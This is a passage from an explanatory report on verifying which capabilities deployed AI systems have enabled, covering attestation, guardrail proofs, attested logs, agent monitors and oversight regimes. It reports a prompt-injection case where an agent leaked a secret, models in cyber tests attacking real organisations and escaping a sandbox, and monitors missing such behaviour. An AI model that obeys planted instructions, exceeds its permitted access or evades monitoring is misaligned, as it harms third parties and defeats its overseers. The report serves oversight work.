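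The signed report can also include a small amount of data chosen by the running program. A program that receives an input *x* and produces a response *r* can include the hash *d* = *h*(*x*, *r*). Anyone who has the input and the response can recompute *d* and confirm that the report matches them. But *d* is only as reliable as the program that calculated it, so the auditor has to know from the measurement that the program hashes the real input and response.

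The auditor can check the server once and issue a result that the vendor shows to anybody who asks, so the council doesn't have to contact the server itself. However, the result may be weeks old when the council sees it. Alternatively, the council can get new evidence from the server and forward it to the auditor. Birkholz and colleagues compare the first arrangement to a passport and the second to an employer's background check.

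### A setting inside the measurement and one outside it

Suppose face matching is off in the authority's configuration file, which the server loads last. The table shows the measurement after each component, with four invented characters in place of each hash.

| Component loaded | Measurement if face matching is off | Measurement if it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3a7c | 3a7c |
| Operating system | d815 | d815 |
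| Video-analysis program, version 7.4.1 | 60be | 60be |
| Configuration file | 8b3f | e04a |

The auditor has approved 8b3f, so a report with e04a shows that something is different. Settings have few possible values, so the auditor can also work out what changed by calculating the measurement for a file with face matching on and finding that it equals e04a. Even 20 on/off settings have only about a million combinations, which a laptop can try in seconds if the auditor knows everything else the server loaded.

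Suppose an administrator can turn on face matching from the program's settings page while the server is running. The program keeps the new value in memory and starts matching faces. Nothing reloads the configuration file, so the measurement stays at 8b3f. The next report has a valid signature, the right challenge and the approved measurement. The report is accurate, because the server did start with face matching off, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that it is still off.

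The simplest remedy is to remove the settings page, so that a change requires a restart with a new file. If the authority needs the page, the program can put a hash of its current settings in the data field of every report. The auditor then learns the settings at each challenge but may miss changes between challenges.

Some hardware also lets a running program extend the measurement. If the program does this whenever a setting changes, even turning face matching on for eight seconds and off again leaves a measurement other than 8b3f. A restart resets the measurement, so the auditor also needs a record of restarts.

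All of these remedies depend on somebody having read the program, because a reference value identifies a program without showing what it does. When the source code is public, an auditor can build the program and calculate the value independently. For a closed product, the vendor usually supplies the value, and a match shows only that the server runs what the vendor calls version 7.4.1. If that version contains a second, undocumented way to switch on face matching, the measurement will still match. An independent laboratory could read the code in confidence and publish the value, but it would have to repeat the review for every update, which means 12 reviews a year for a vendor that releases monthly.

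Attestation is particularly useful when a verifier has to check a configuration that outsiders shouldn't see. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public agencies that use a language model to help evaluate grant applications. Applicants could tailor their applications to the model if they knew the scoring rubric, but they also want to know that the agency used the rubric it declared. For each application, the system would produce a signed bundle that links a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text given to the model, the measurement of the model and rubric, and the output.

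An applicant could hash the original file and compare the result with the bundle. But the cleaning, which removes hidden text and other attempts to manipulate the model, happens outside the trusted execution environment, so an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to confirm that the agency hadn't dropped a paragraph. Bicakci also says that the bundle doesn't prove the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

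### Proof that a safeguard ran

A company can advertise a safety filter for its AI agent and then skip or weaken the filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way for users to check that the filter ran on a particular reply.

The company runs a public "wrapper" program that contains the filter and its settings. The hardware measures the wrapper at launch. The wrapper then loads the company's private agent and passes its messages and tool calls through the filter. For each reply, the wrapper obtains a new signed report containing *h*(*x*, *r*), a hash of the user's message *x* and the reply *r*. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and reply, and compares both results with the report.

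The design also allows a weaker version that hashes only the reply, so the company could have got the reply by sending the agent a different message. The formula also lacks a separate challenge, but a user can get much the same effect by including a random number in the message.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment. As safeguards, they used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

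| Task | Ordinary machine | Trusted execution environment | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the reply in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the reply in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the average of the two Llama Guard rows, but the average across all four rows is about 30%. Times varied a lot between requests, so neither figure is precise. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole wrapper and its operating system have to fit in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

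The team changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the signed report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the system detected every change. Hashes and signatures should catch all of these, so the test mostly shows that the team implemented them correctly.

The safeguards were much less reliable. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false. A valid proof can therefore accompany an unsafe reply. The company can also deliberately make this more likely. The filter's code has to be public so that users can calculate the measurement, and the company can test replies against it until it finds unsafe ones that get through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

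The hardware doesn't measure the agent, which the wrapper loads later. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the trusted execution environment, the agent could bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to written instructions that can't run as code.

In the experiments, Llama Guard also ran on an outside service. The wrapper's code specifies which service to call and can check that it has reached the right one, but the attestation doesn't cover the model the service ran. A verifier who doubts the service would need an outside test like those used for relays.

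The same design could support a claim about a capability. If a public wrapper refuses every request to use the web, the transport authority could prove that its chatbot wrote a given answer without using the web, while keeping the chatbot's instructions private. The wrapper would also have to switch off any web search that the model's vendor runs on its own computers. Jin and colleagues tested only the two safeguards, so nobody yet knows how well this would work.

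### An attested log of what leaves the system

Attestation can help with events that a hash-chained log leaves out, because a verifier can learn which program writes the log and read its code. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents CORDE, a system that combines attestation with a tamper-evident log.

CORDE runs a language model and its agent inside a trusted execution environment, so the company offering the service can't read users' messages. The agent often has to send data out, such as a search query. The program must first record the exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that runs in a second trusted execution environment, and it sends the data only after the log confirms the entry.

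If the model service and the log are attested separately, the company could run two copies of the log, write the entries to one and show users the other. Both copies would pass because both run the approved software. CORDE prevents this by having each log generate its own key pair when it starts, with the public key identifying that log. Before sending any data, the user checks the measurements of the model service and the log software, and which log the service is tied to. When the user later asks for the entries, the log signs the number of the latest one, so the user can confirm that none is missing. Saved conversations are encrypted, and the log releases the key only to services that have the approved measurement and are tied to the same log.

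Shiina and colleagues show how this could expose a leak. They gave an agent a made-up secret, asked it not to share the secret, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent it, but its reply gave only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the log entry contained the outgoing request, including the secret.

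In a larger test, the agent attempted 723 tasks that involved services such as shopping and music. All 13,402 requests that reached those services matched an entry in the log. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. The comparison system also ran in a trusted execution environment, so this figure excludes any time the environment itself adds. The percentage was also small because the model was slow. Logging took about 0.8 seconds per task, which would be around 5% of a 15-second task.

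With such a log, a missing entry is much stronger evidence that the service did not send data out. If a user's complete log contains no web request, the attested service probably sent none on that user's behalf. But the log covers only data that leaves the protected area, so a face search that ran entirely inside would produce no entry unless somebody changed the program to record it. Users can also read only their own entries. To find out whether anybody used web access, an auditor would need the cooperation of many users or a different rule about who can read the log.

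CORDE also depends on trust in several parties. The user, or an auditor the user trusts, must have reviewed the code. An automatic checker examined part of the code in under eight minutes, but the checker treats some components as trustworthy, including the software that runs the model. Shiina and colleagues assume that the company won't do anything that leaves visible evidence, such as logging data in an encoded form that only the company can read. If too many of the log's computers fail at once, the entries become unavailable and the user sees an error. The user can't always tell such a failure from an attempt to hide something.

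### Attesting an agent's actions

An agent can also misbehave while running exactly the approved code. The agent in the café test did so because it followed an instruction on a web page, and measuring its code would have given the same result before and after. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), also from November, proposes attesting what an agent does instead of what code it runs.

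AEGIS monitors AI agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. Each agent gets a profile listing the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitoring program on each computer records when the agent opens or changes a file, contacts an address, sends data or starts another program. Every second, the program signs the record and sends it to a central service, which compares it with the profile. The service can slow, suspend or stop the agent.

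AEGIS caught all four kinds of attack in each of three trials. Detection took about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. By then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough for a password. Six ordinary workflows with 42 permitted actions produced no false alarms, though such a small test can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. The central check used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. In a deliberately extreme test that only read files, monitoring made reading 28% slower.

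The result also depended partly on a list of known attack patterns. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when the team switched that list off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as the profile, because it raises no alarm when the profile wrongly permits an action.

This kind of record can show that an agent contacted the web even though its settings listed web access as off. It wouldn't show that a program allowed to read video had started matching faces, since the program might open the same files either way.

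AEGIS also depends on the operating system and whoever controls it being trustworthy. It can protect a deployer from an agent that an attacker has taken over, but it offers little to an outsider who distrusts the deployer, because the deployer's administrators could interfere with the monitor. Running the monitor and the operating system inside a trusted execution environment would at least let an outsider check that both started in their approved versions.

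### Copies that never report

Attestation can prove that one configuration ran, but it can't rule out another copy running elsewhere, because a challenge tests only the machine that answers it. The transport authority could send the same video to a second server that has face matching switched on and never tell the auditor about that server. The first server would still pass every check.

The second copy may be another run on the same machine. A grant agency could evaluate an application three times and keep the result it prefers, and all three bundles would be genuine. To expose this, the system would have to number the runs and give the auditor the whole list.

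The severity of the problem depends on who controls the input. Someone who sends a confidential document to an attested service can encrypt it so that only a machine with the approved measurement can read it, even if other copies of the service exist. Passengers filmed by the authority's cameras have no such control, because the authority already has the video and can copy it.

The authority could give up some of that control by routing all its video through attested machines. Each camera would encrypt its video, and a separate organisation would release the key only to machines with the measurement 8b3f. A second server would receive data it couldn't read. Birkholz and colleagues describe protecting AI models in the same way, with the manufacturer releasing a model, or the key to it, only after a successful attestation. The authority could still install extra cameras, and staff may need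 to export readable video for the police. The attested program could log each export, but it couldn't control what the recipient did with the video.

The vendor could instead release its face-matching software only to attested machines. This restriction prevents unapproved copies of that product, but a deployer could still buy face matching from another vendor. It would work better for a capability that only one company can supply.

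Outsiders can also refuse results that arrive without a valid attestation report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that won't do business with a system in an unknown state. A court could similarly refuse evidence from an unattested video search. Such refusals make unattested copies of the system less useful, but investigators could still use one to find a suspect and then build the case from other evidence.

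The most demanding approach is to account for all the hardware. Suppose the authority owns 12 suitable servers and the auditor has each one's public key. The auditor challenges each server at random times, on average every ten minutes. A server that spends an hour running something else has about a 0.25% chance of receiving no challenge in that hour, since e⁻⁶ is about 0.0025. Servers also fail for innocent reasons, so the parties would need an allowance for missed challenges, like the one for missing days in the contract clause.

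This calculation assumes that the approved software occupies the whole server. Often it occupies only part, and the auditor would have to know what the rest is doing. The calculation also assumes that the list of servers is complete. Purchase records and electricity use might reveal a hidden room full of the specialised processors that large models need, but they won't reveal a face search on a laptop. For the transport authority, controlling where readable video can go is therefore more promising than counting computers.

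### What the large clouds offer

Many deployers can't use attestation yet because their vendor doesn't offer it. *Beyond Training* examined documentation dated 22 May 2026 and found that Google and Amazon both rent out machines that can produce attestation reports, but neither offered these reports through its hosted-model service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively). Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential processing for customers' requests. Nvidia's H100 and B200 processors, which run many of these models, have the necessary hardware support.

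The survey left out Microsoft's Azure because it largely resells OpenAI's models, and so may have missed the main exception. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in a trusted execution environment and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. If the policy works as described, a customer could check for the hidden instructions that outside tests have trouble detecting.

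The situation may have changed since May. Shiina and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar services. Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, still calls the field an open area of exploration in the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, and lists software updates and incidents among the difficulties.

*Beyond Training* attributes the gap to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. This is mostly convincing, since Shiina and colleagues ran their whole system on rented Azure machines with an H100. A deployer that needs attestation now can do the same with an open-weight model, but it has to run the service itself and can't use the strongest closed models.

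### When the deployer owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack on the trusted execution environments in recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, as did two previously published attacks on older equipment. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the new attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's processors.

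The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. However, AMD did release updates in December 2025 for a different problem that also requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Verifiers should therefore check that a machine has current firmware before relying on its reports.

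The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly worries about hackers or a curious administrator. It is much less reassuring when a deployer uses its own machine to prove something about itself, because the deployer then has a motive to cheat, unlimited time with the machine, and no guard watching. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns.

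A deployer that succeeded in such an attack might be able to produce genuine-looking reports for software it never ran. The transport authority is unlikely to go to that trouble to hide a trial of face matching, because using a second computer would be easier, but an intelligence agency might. *Beyond Training* rates 20 methods of oversight, including attestation, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

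The best protection is to put the machine somewhere the deployer can't reach it, such as an independent cloud company's data centre. The verifier can then accept reports only from specific machines known to be there, rather than from any processor the chip maker has sold. The verifier must then trust the cloud company, as Jin and colleagues trust Amazon. This helps less when the cloud company is also the vendor whose claim the verifier wants to check. If the machine has to stay in the deployer's building, seals and surprise inspections make tampering riskier, but they require the visits that remote attestation was meant to avoid.

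With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier could confirm mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without seeing the model or trusting the hardware. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but Bicakci considers them to require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, and none of the vendors in *Beyond Training* offers them. A proof would also cover only the run it describes, so the deployer could still have an unreported copy of the model.

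## General-purpose models, agents and deployers who resist checking

Face matching is fairly easy to verify because it has its own setting and a verifier can test it with a photograph. Most of what a general-purpose language model can do has no such setting. The same model can translate a contract, write a program or look for flaws in a bank's software, and no administration page lists these abilities. Checking becomes harder when the deployer turns the model into an agent, which works through many steps and uses tools such as a web browser.

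### Why there are few clean switches

An agent's abilities depend on the model and on everything the deployer connects to it. Tools let the agent search files or run programs, and internet access lets it reach other people's systems. A connected account lets it act with an employee's permissions. Safeguards remove abilities, often with classifiers, which are separate models that block certain requests or answers. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can add skills or make the model less likely to refuse.

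Settings that are harmless separately may be harmful together. An agent that reads email but can't contact the outside world can't leak a message, and neither can one that browses the web but sees no email. An agent with both abilities can leak a message by putting its text into the address of a web page it requests. A verifier who approves twelve tools one at a time hasn't considered any of the 66 pairs they form.

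An agent that is allowed to run commands can get around many other settings. Suppose the transport authority lets an agent run commands on a computer that holds its video archive and has internet access. The agent could download free face-matching software and run it. Face matching would have been available to the agent from the start, even though nobody at the authority had bought it or turned it on, and the software wasn't on the computer before the download.

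Capability also depends on how much computing the deployer uses for each task. *Beyond Training* describes how capability increasingly comes from the way companies run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem repeatedly. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a system in one attempt, 100 independent attempts give it about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A deployer that allowed those extra attempts could still truthfully report that the model, tools and safeguards hadn't changed.

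### What a list of enabled capabilities should contain

Nobody can list everything an agent might do, so a useful list records the conditions under which the agent works. The table gives such a list for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands. The deployer is an imaginary bank that reaches the model through Bedrock, Amazon's hosted-model service.

| Entry | What the bank might declare | Where a verifier could check |
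|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2, not fine-tuned | Cloud settings and bills |
| Safeguards | Standard, with no exemption for security work | Confirmation from Anthropic |
| Tools | Edit one set of files and run commands; no web search | Settings on each developer's computer |
| Network | The bank's code server and one software library | Firewall rules, and a test from the computer |
| Connected accounts | Read-only access to bug reports | Permissions in the bug-tracking system |
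| Human approval | Required before any command that changes a live system | Settings, and a sample of sessions |
| Computing | At most two hours and five million tokens per task | Usage records |
| Records | Prompts and answers kept for 30 days | Retention setting in the cloud account |

The entries apply to only one route to the model. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Code follows the retention setting of the bank's cloud environment when it runs through Bedrock, and Amazon holds the data. If a developer signs in to Anthropic directly, the setting of an Anthropic workspace applies instead. The bank therefore needs a separate list for each route and a way to block the routes it hasn't listed.

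A verifier with time to test only one entry should probably choose the network. An agent with web search switched off can still reach the web if it can run a command that downloads a page. A firewall outside the agent's computer works whichever tool the agent tries, and the verifier can test it by running a harmless command that tries to contact a forbidden address.

An independent record of tool calls would help with several other entries. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) describes a feature that lets a customer's security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. The feature works with other companies' security software, and one configuration covers all of Anthropic's Claude products. The bank could compare that software's count of tool calls with the vendor's log. But the agent could write and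 start a program that contacts other machines without further tool calls, so the bank would still need network records.

Even with a complete list, a verifier can't be sure what the agent can do. Two banks with identical lists could get different results if one has a badly protected database on its internal network. The verifier can use the list to decide which conditions to reproduce in a test and which changes should prompt a new test.

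### Fewer safeguards for vetted customers

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic). A test that identifies the model might therefore give the same result for both, and a verifier could distinguish them only by sending a request that Fable's safeguards block.

Vendors also relax safeguards for some customers. A security specialist who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous may send the same request as a criminal who wants to exploit it, so a filter that stops the criminal also stops the specialist. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vet customers and refuse fewer requests from those they approve.

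Anthropic's version, the Cyber Verification Program, used to have a single level of access but now has three tiers for recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Large organisations and those using the API can apply for any tier, while individuals can get only the Defense Access tier. Anthropic asks applicants for identity details, a description of their security work and an "attestation" to the security controls their tier requires. This attestation is a written assurance with no signed hardware report behind it, so it has the same weakness as other declarations.

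OpenAI's Daybreak program has tiers called Blue and Red (OpenAI). Before approving a request, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An earlier scheme for GPT-5.5 also had two levels above the default. OpenAI intended the lower one for most defensive work and the higher one, a separate model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised tasks such as authorised attempts to break into a system.

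After a customer is approved for relaxed safeguards under Daybreak, an administrator must still enable the program for a user or project. In OpenAI's programming app, the user then turns on a toggle for reduced refusals. In the API, each request has a field for this setting, and with at least one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, omitting the field keeps the standard safeguards (OpenAI). A verifier who wants to know whether anyone used the relaxed setting therefore needs the field's value from each request, because the vendor's list of approved customers shows only who could have used it.

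After approval, vendors mainly check use by looking for suspicious patterns. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had "zero data retention". One reason is that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and a system that discards each request immediately can't connect them (Anthropic). An earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program's rules also required customers to have data retention turned on (Anthropic).

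Many banks and hospitals objected to the vendor holding their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity and sends warnings straight to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read anything. In November, Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that the system had entered public beta. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use two Fable models with zero retention, so a verifier can't assume that the 30-day rule applied to every customer after June.

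The arrangement works well when someone has stolen a bank's passwords, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It is much weaker if the bank itself is misusing the model, since the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's description does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a warning or deletes the records.

OpenAI's planned equivalent gives the vendor slightly more information. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer therefore can't suppress the alert by ignoring it. But OpenAI would have to act on very little information, and an honest security firm could lose access over a false alarm unless it agreed to share some of its data.

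A regulator gets no information from either system unless the law or a contract provides for it. The vendor could send the regulator a monthly count of each customer's alerts by category. This would reveal little about any customer's work but would at least show which customers deserved a closer look.

### Internet access by mistake and by choice

Two sets of cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how much can depend on a single setting. In both, the testers turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what it could do without them. The model then had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

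| | Anthropic's tests | The UK government's test |
|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | Off | On |
| Actual internet access | On | On |
| Cyber safeguards | Off, deliberately | Off, deliberately |
| Problem with the instructions | They said there was no internet access | Some wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution |
| How the testers found out | A review of old transcripts | A security alert about outgoing data |

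Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first case. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

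Anthropic named several checks that could have prevented this, including validating every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs during the tests. The simplest check is to send a harmless request from each test machine to an outside address. This takes seconds and tests the connection itself, while the sentence in the instructions recorded only what someone believed about the connection.

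The first review also relied partly on such beliefs. Anthropic explained in September that it had searched the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but had missed others that also had access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further incident of similar severity. Searching all the records for evidence of internet use was a better method, because nobody had to know in advance which machines were misconfigured.

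The models' own statements were unreliable evidence about their surroundings. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors missed the incident because they also treated the model's reasoning as sound, but Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour (Anthropic). A verifier checking whether an agent has internet access should give network records more weight than anything the agent writes.

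The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the agents in one of its tests internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents used this access to act against real people and organisations, most seriously by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

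For this test, a list with the entry "internet access: on" would have been accurate but of little use. The agents needed to reach a few sites with tools, but the setting let them reach almost everything else. An entry naming the permitted addresses would have made it obvious that the agents had more access than they needed. AISI's staff noticed only because general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They had no monitoring in place for the test itself.

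AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

A capable agent may get around a correct setting. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Anthropic). Anyone who inspected the environment's settings beforehand could have correctly reported that internet access was off. In the terms used for BriefCam and Flock, internet access was reachable but not enabled.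 Verifiers can usually ignore this possibility with ordinary software, but with the strongest agents they need to monitor what crosses the system's boundary as well as check its settings.

### Oversight methods against a deployer who cheats

Everyone in these test cases wanted to know the true settings, but they got one wrong for months. A deployer with a reason to hide a capability can also falsify records or keep a second system. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, tries to estimate how well 20 methods of overseeing a running model would work against such deployers.

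Ansari first rates whether the technology exists. Fifteen methods have a basis in commercial products today, including records of tokens used, tests of a model's capabilities and limits on an agent's tools. Two are within about three years of use, two need longer research, and one, measuring the energy each request uses, is speculative. The rating is generous in that a method counts as deployable if a major provider sells the underlying technology, even if no regulator could rely on it yet.

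Ansari's second rating is of how adequate each method is against different opponents. Ansari combines three levels of skill and resources with four roles (the developer, the deployer, the user, and somebody who fine-tunes the model or builds tools around it), which makes 12 kinds of opponent. A rating applies to 154 combinations of the 20 methods and these opponents. Ansari judges the method adequate in 38, partly adequate in 68 and inadequate in 48. None of the 38 adequate ratings involves a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

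A method can therefore be widely available and still fail in most of the cases where it matters. All three vendors that Ansari examined in detail offer limits on an agent's tools, but these limits are adequate against only two of the nine kinds of opponent to which they apply. Whoever fine-tunes a model can train away the safeguards inside it, but controls outside the model, such as a firewall, can stay in place after fine-tuning.

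These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rated the readiness of seven of the 20 methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, but it is little evidence for the ratings of how well the methods work against opponents. The study also considers each method separately, and a deployer that can defeat each one alone may struggle to keep false bills, logs and test results consistent with one another.

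### Six layers for checking international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states, though it addresses a different problem, which is how rival governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of specialised chips for months. The governments would have to check the computing each side declares and make sure nobody is using a large amount of undeclared computing. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each meant to give largely independent evidence on both points.

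| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of what it ran | Rivals may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
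| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence themselves | Hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues base this on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They think states could eventually become confident of compliance, but that the three technical layers can probably be circumvented until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. These conclusions are compatible with Ansari's ratings because the ratings mostly concern software that vendors already sell, while the six layers include equipment that nobody has built or tested against a serious opponent.

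Several layers together can be much stronger than one. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But some misses would be related. For example, a government that staffs a secret project with a few loyal people weakens both the whistleblower program and the interviews, so those two shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

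The proposal is also better suited to rules about large training runs than to rules about what an agent may do. Suppose meters show that a data centre did 100 units of computing, with an error of five either way, and the declared work accounts for 98. A secret training run of 20 units would have left a gap much larger than the error. Giving an existing agent internet access, or removing its safeguards, may use so little extra computing that the difference falls within the error. Inspectors could still find the change by re-running declared work with the declared settings and comparing the outputs, but only if their sample included the affected requests.

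Strong verification is itself risky because inspectors could steal models or learn military secrets. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting it to large-scale computing and thoroughly vetting the devices. If a verification tool can also switch something off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A vendor that can watch or change a customer's system has power over that customer. Microsoft used this power when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. Such power is also at issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government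 refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

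The government's concern is understandable if the vendor hosts the model or supplies its updates. A commander can't depend on a system that a company might alter during an operation, by choice, by mistake or because of a hack. Even a record of which functions the military used, and when, could reveal an operation to anyone who obtained it.

A vendor that can't see how a customer uses its system can't tell whether the customer is keeping to the agreed uses. Outsiders have little other information about the Defense Department's uses, because the department is exempt from the federal inventory of AI uses. If the government had given the assurances, nobody outside it could have checked them.

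The two kinds of power can be separated to some extent. The military could run a fixed version of the model that only its own staff can update, so the vendor could not change it remotely. An inspector with security clearance, independent of the unit using the model, could read the settings and usage logs and report only whether a forbidden capability was enabled. However, the fixed version would lack the vendor's security fixes until somebody installed them, and the inspector would still work for the government. Anthropic would have to trust that inspector, but it would have more than a promise to rely on, and the Pentagon would not give the company any control over its operations.

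### When the vendor is also the deployer

AI companies use their own models, often before anyone else can. When they do, no customer holds a second set of records, no contract provides for an audit, and the people who choose the safeguards may also be inconvenienced by them. Outsiders can't probe a model that is available only inside the company.

Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is too short to test an agent that may work for many hours with access to a company's network. The institute argues for staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated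 authorisation, each of which would also produce dated records of what was enabled.

The law requires some disclosure about internal use but little about settings. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company could comply without telling the public which of its internal agents have internet access or run without safeguards.

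The EU's AI Act also covers systems that a company deploys internally, with only narrow exceptions, according to legal research cited in *Beyond Training*. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in any detail how those obligations apply to a running model. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge during development, but AISI wants to contribute to voluntary standards, not to impose requirements.

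For now, the best outside checks depend on the company's consent. After the incidents in its tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it (Anthropic). That is more access than most verifiers in the BriefCam and Flock cases had, but Anthropic granted it after the harm, and another company could refuse.

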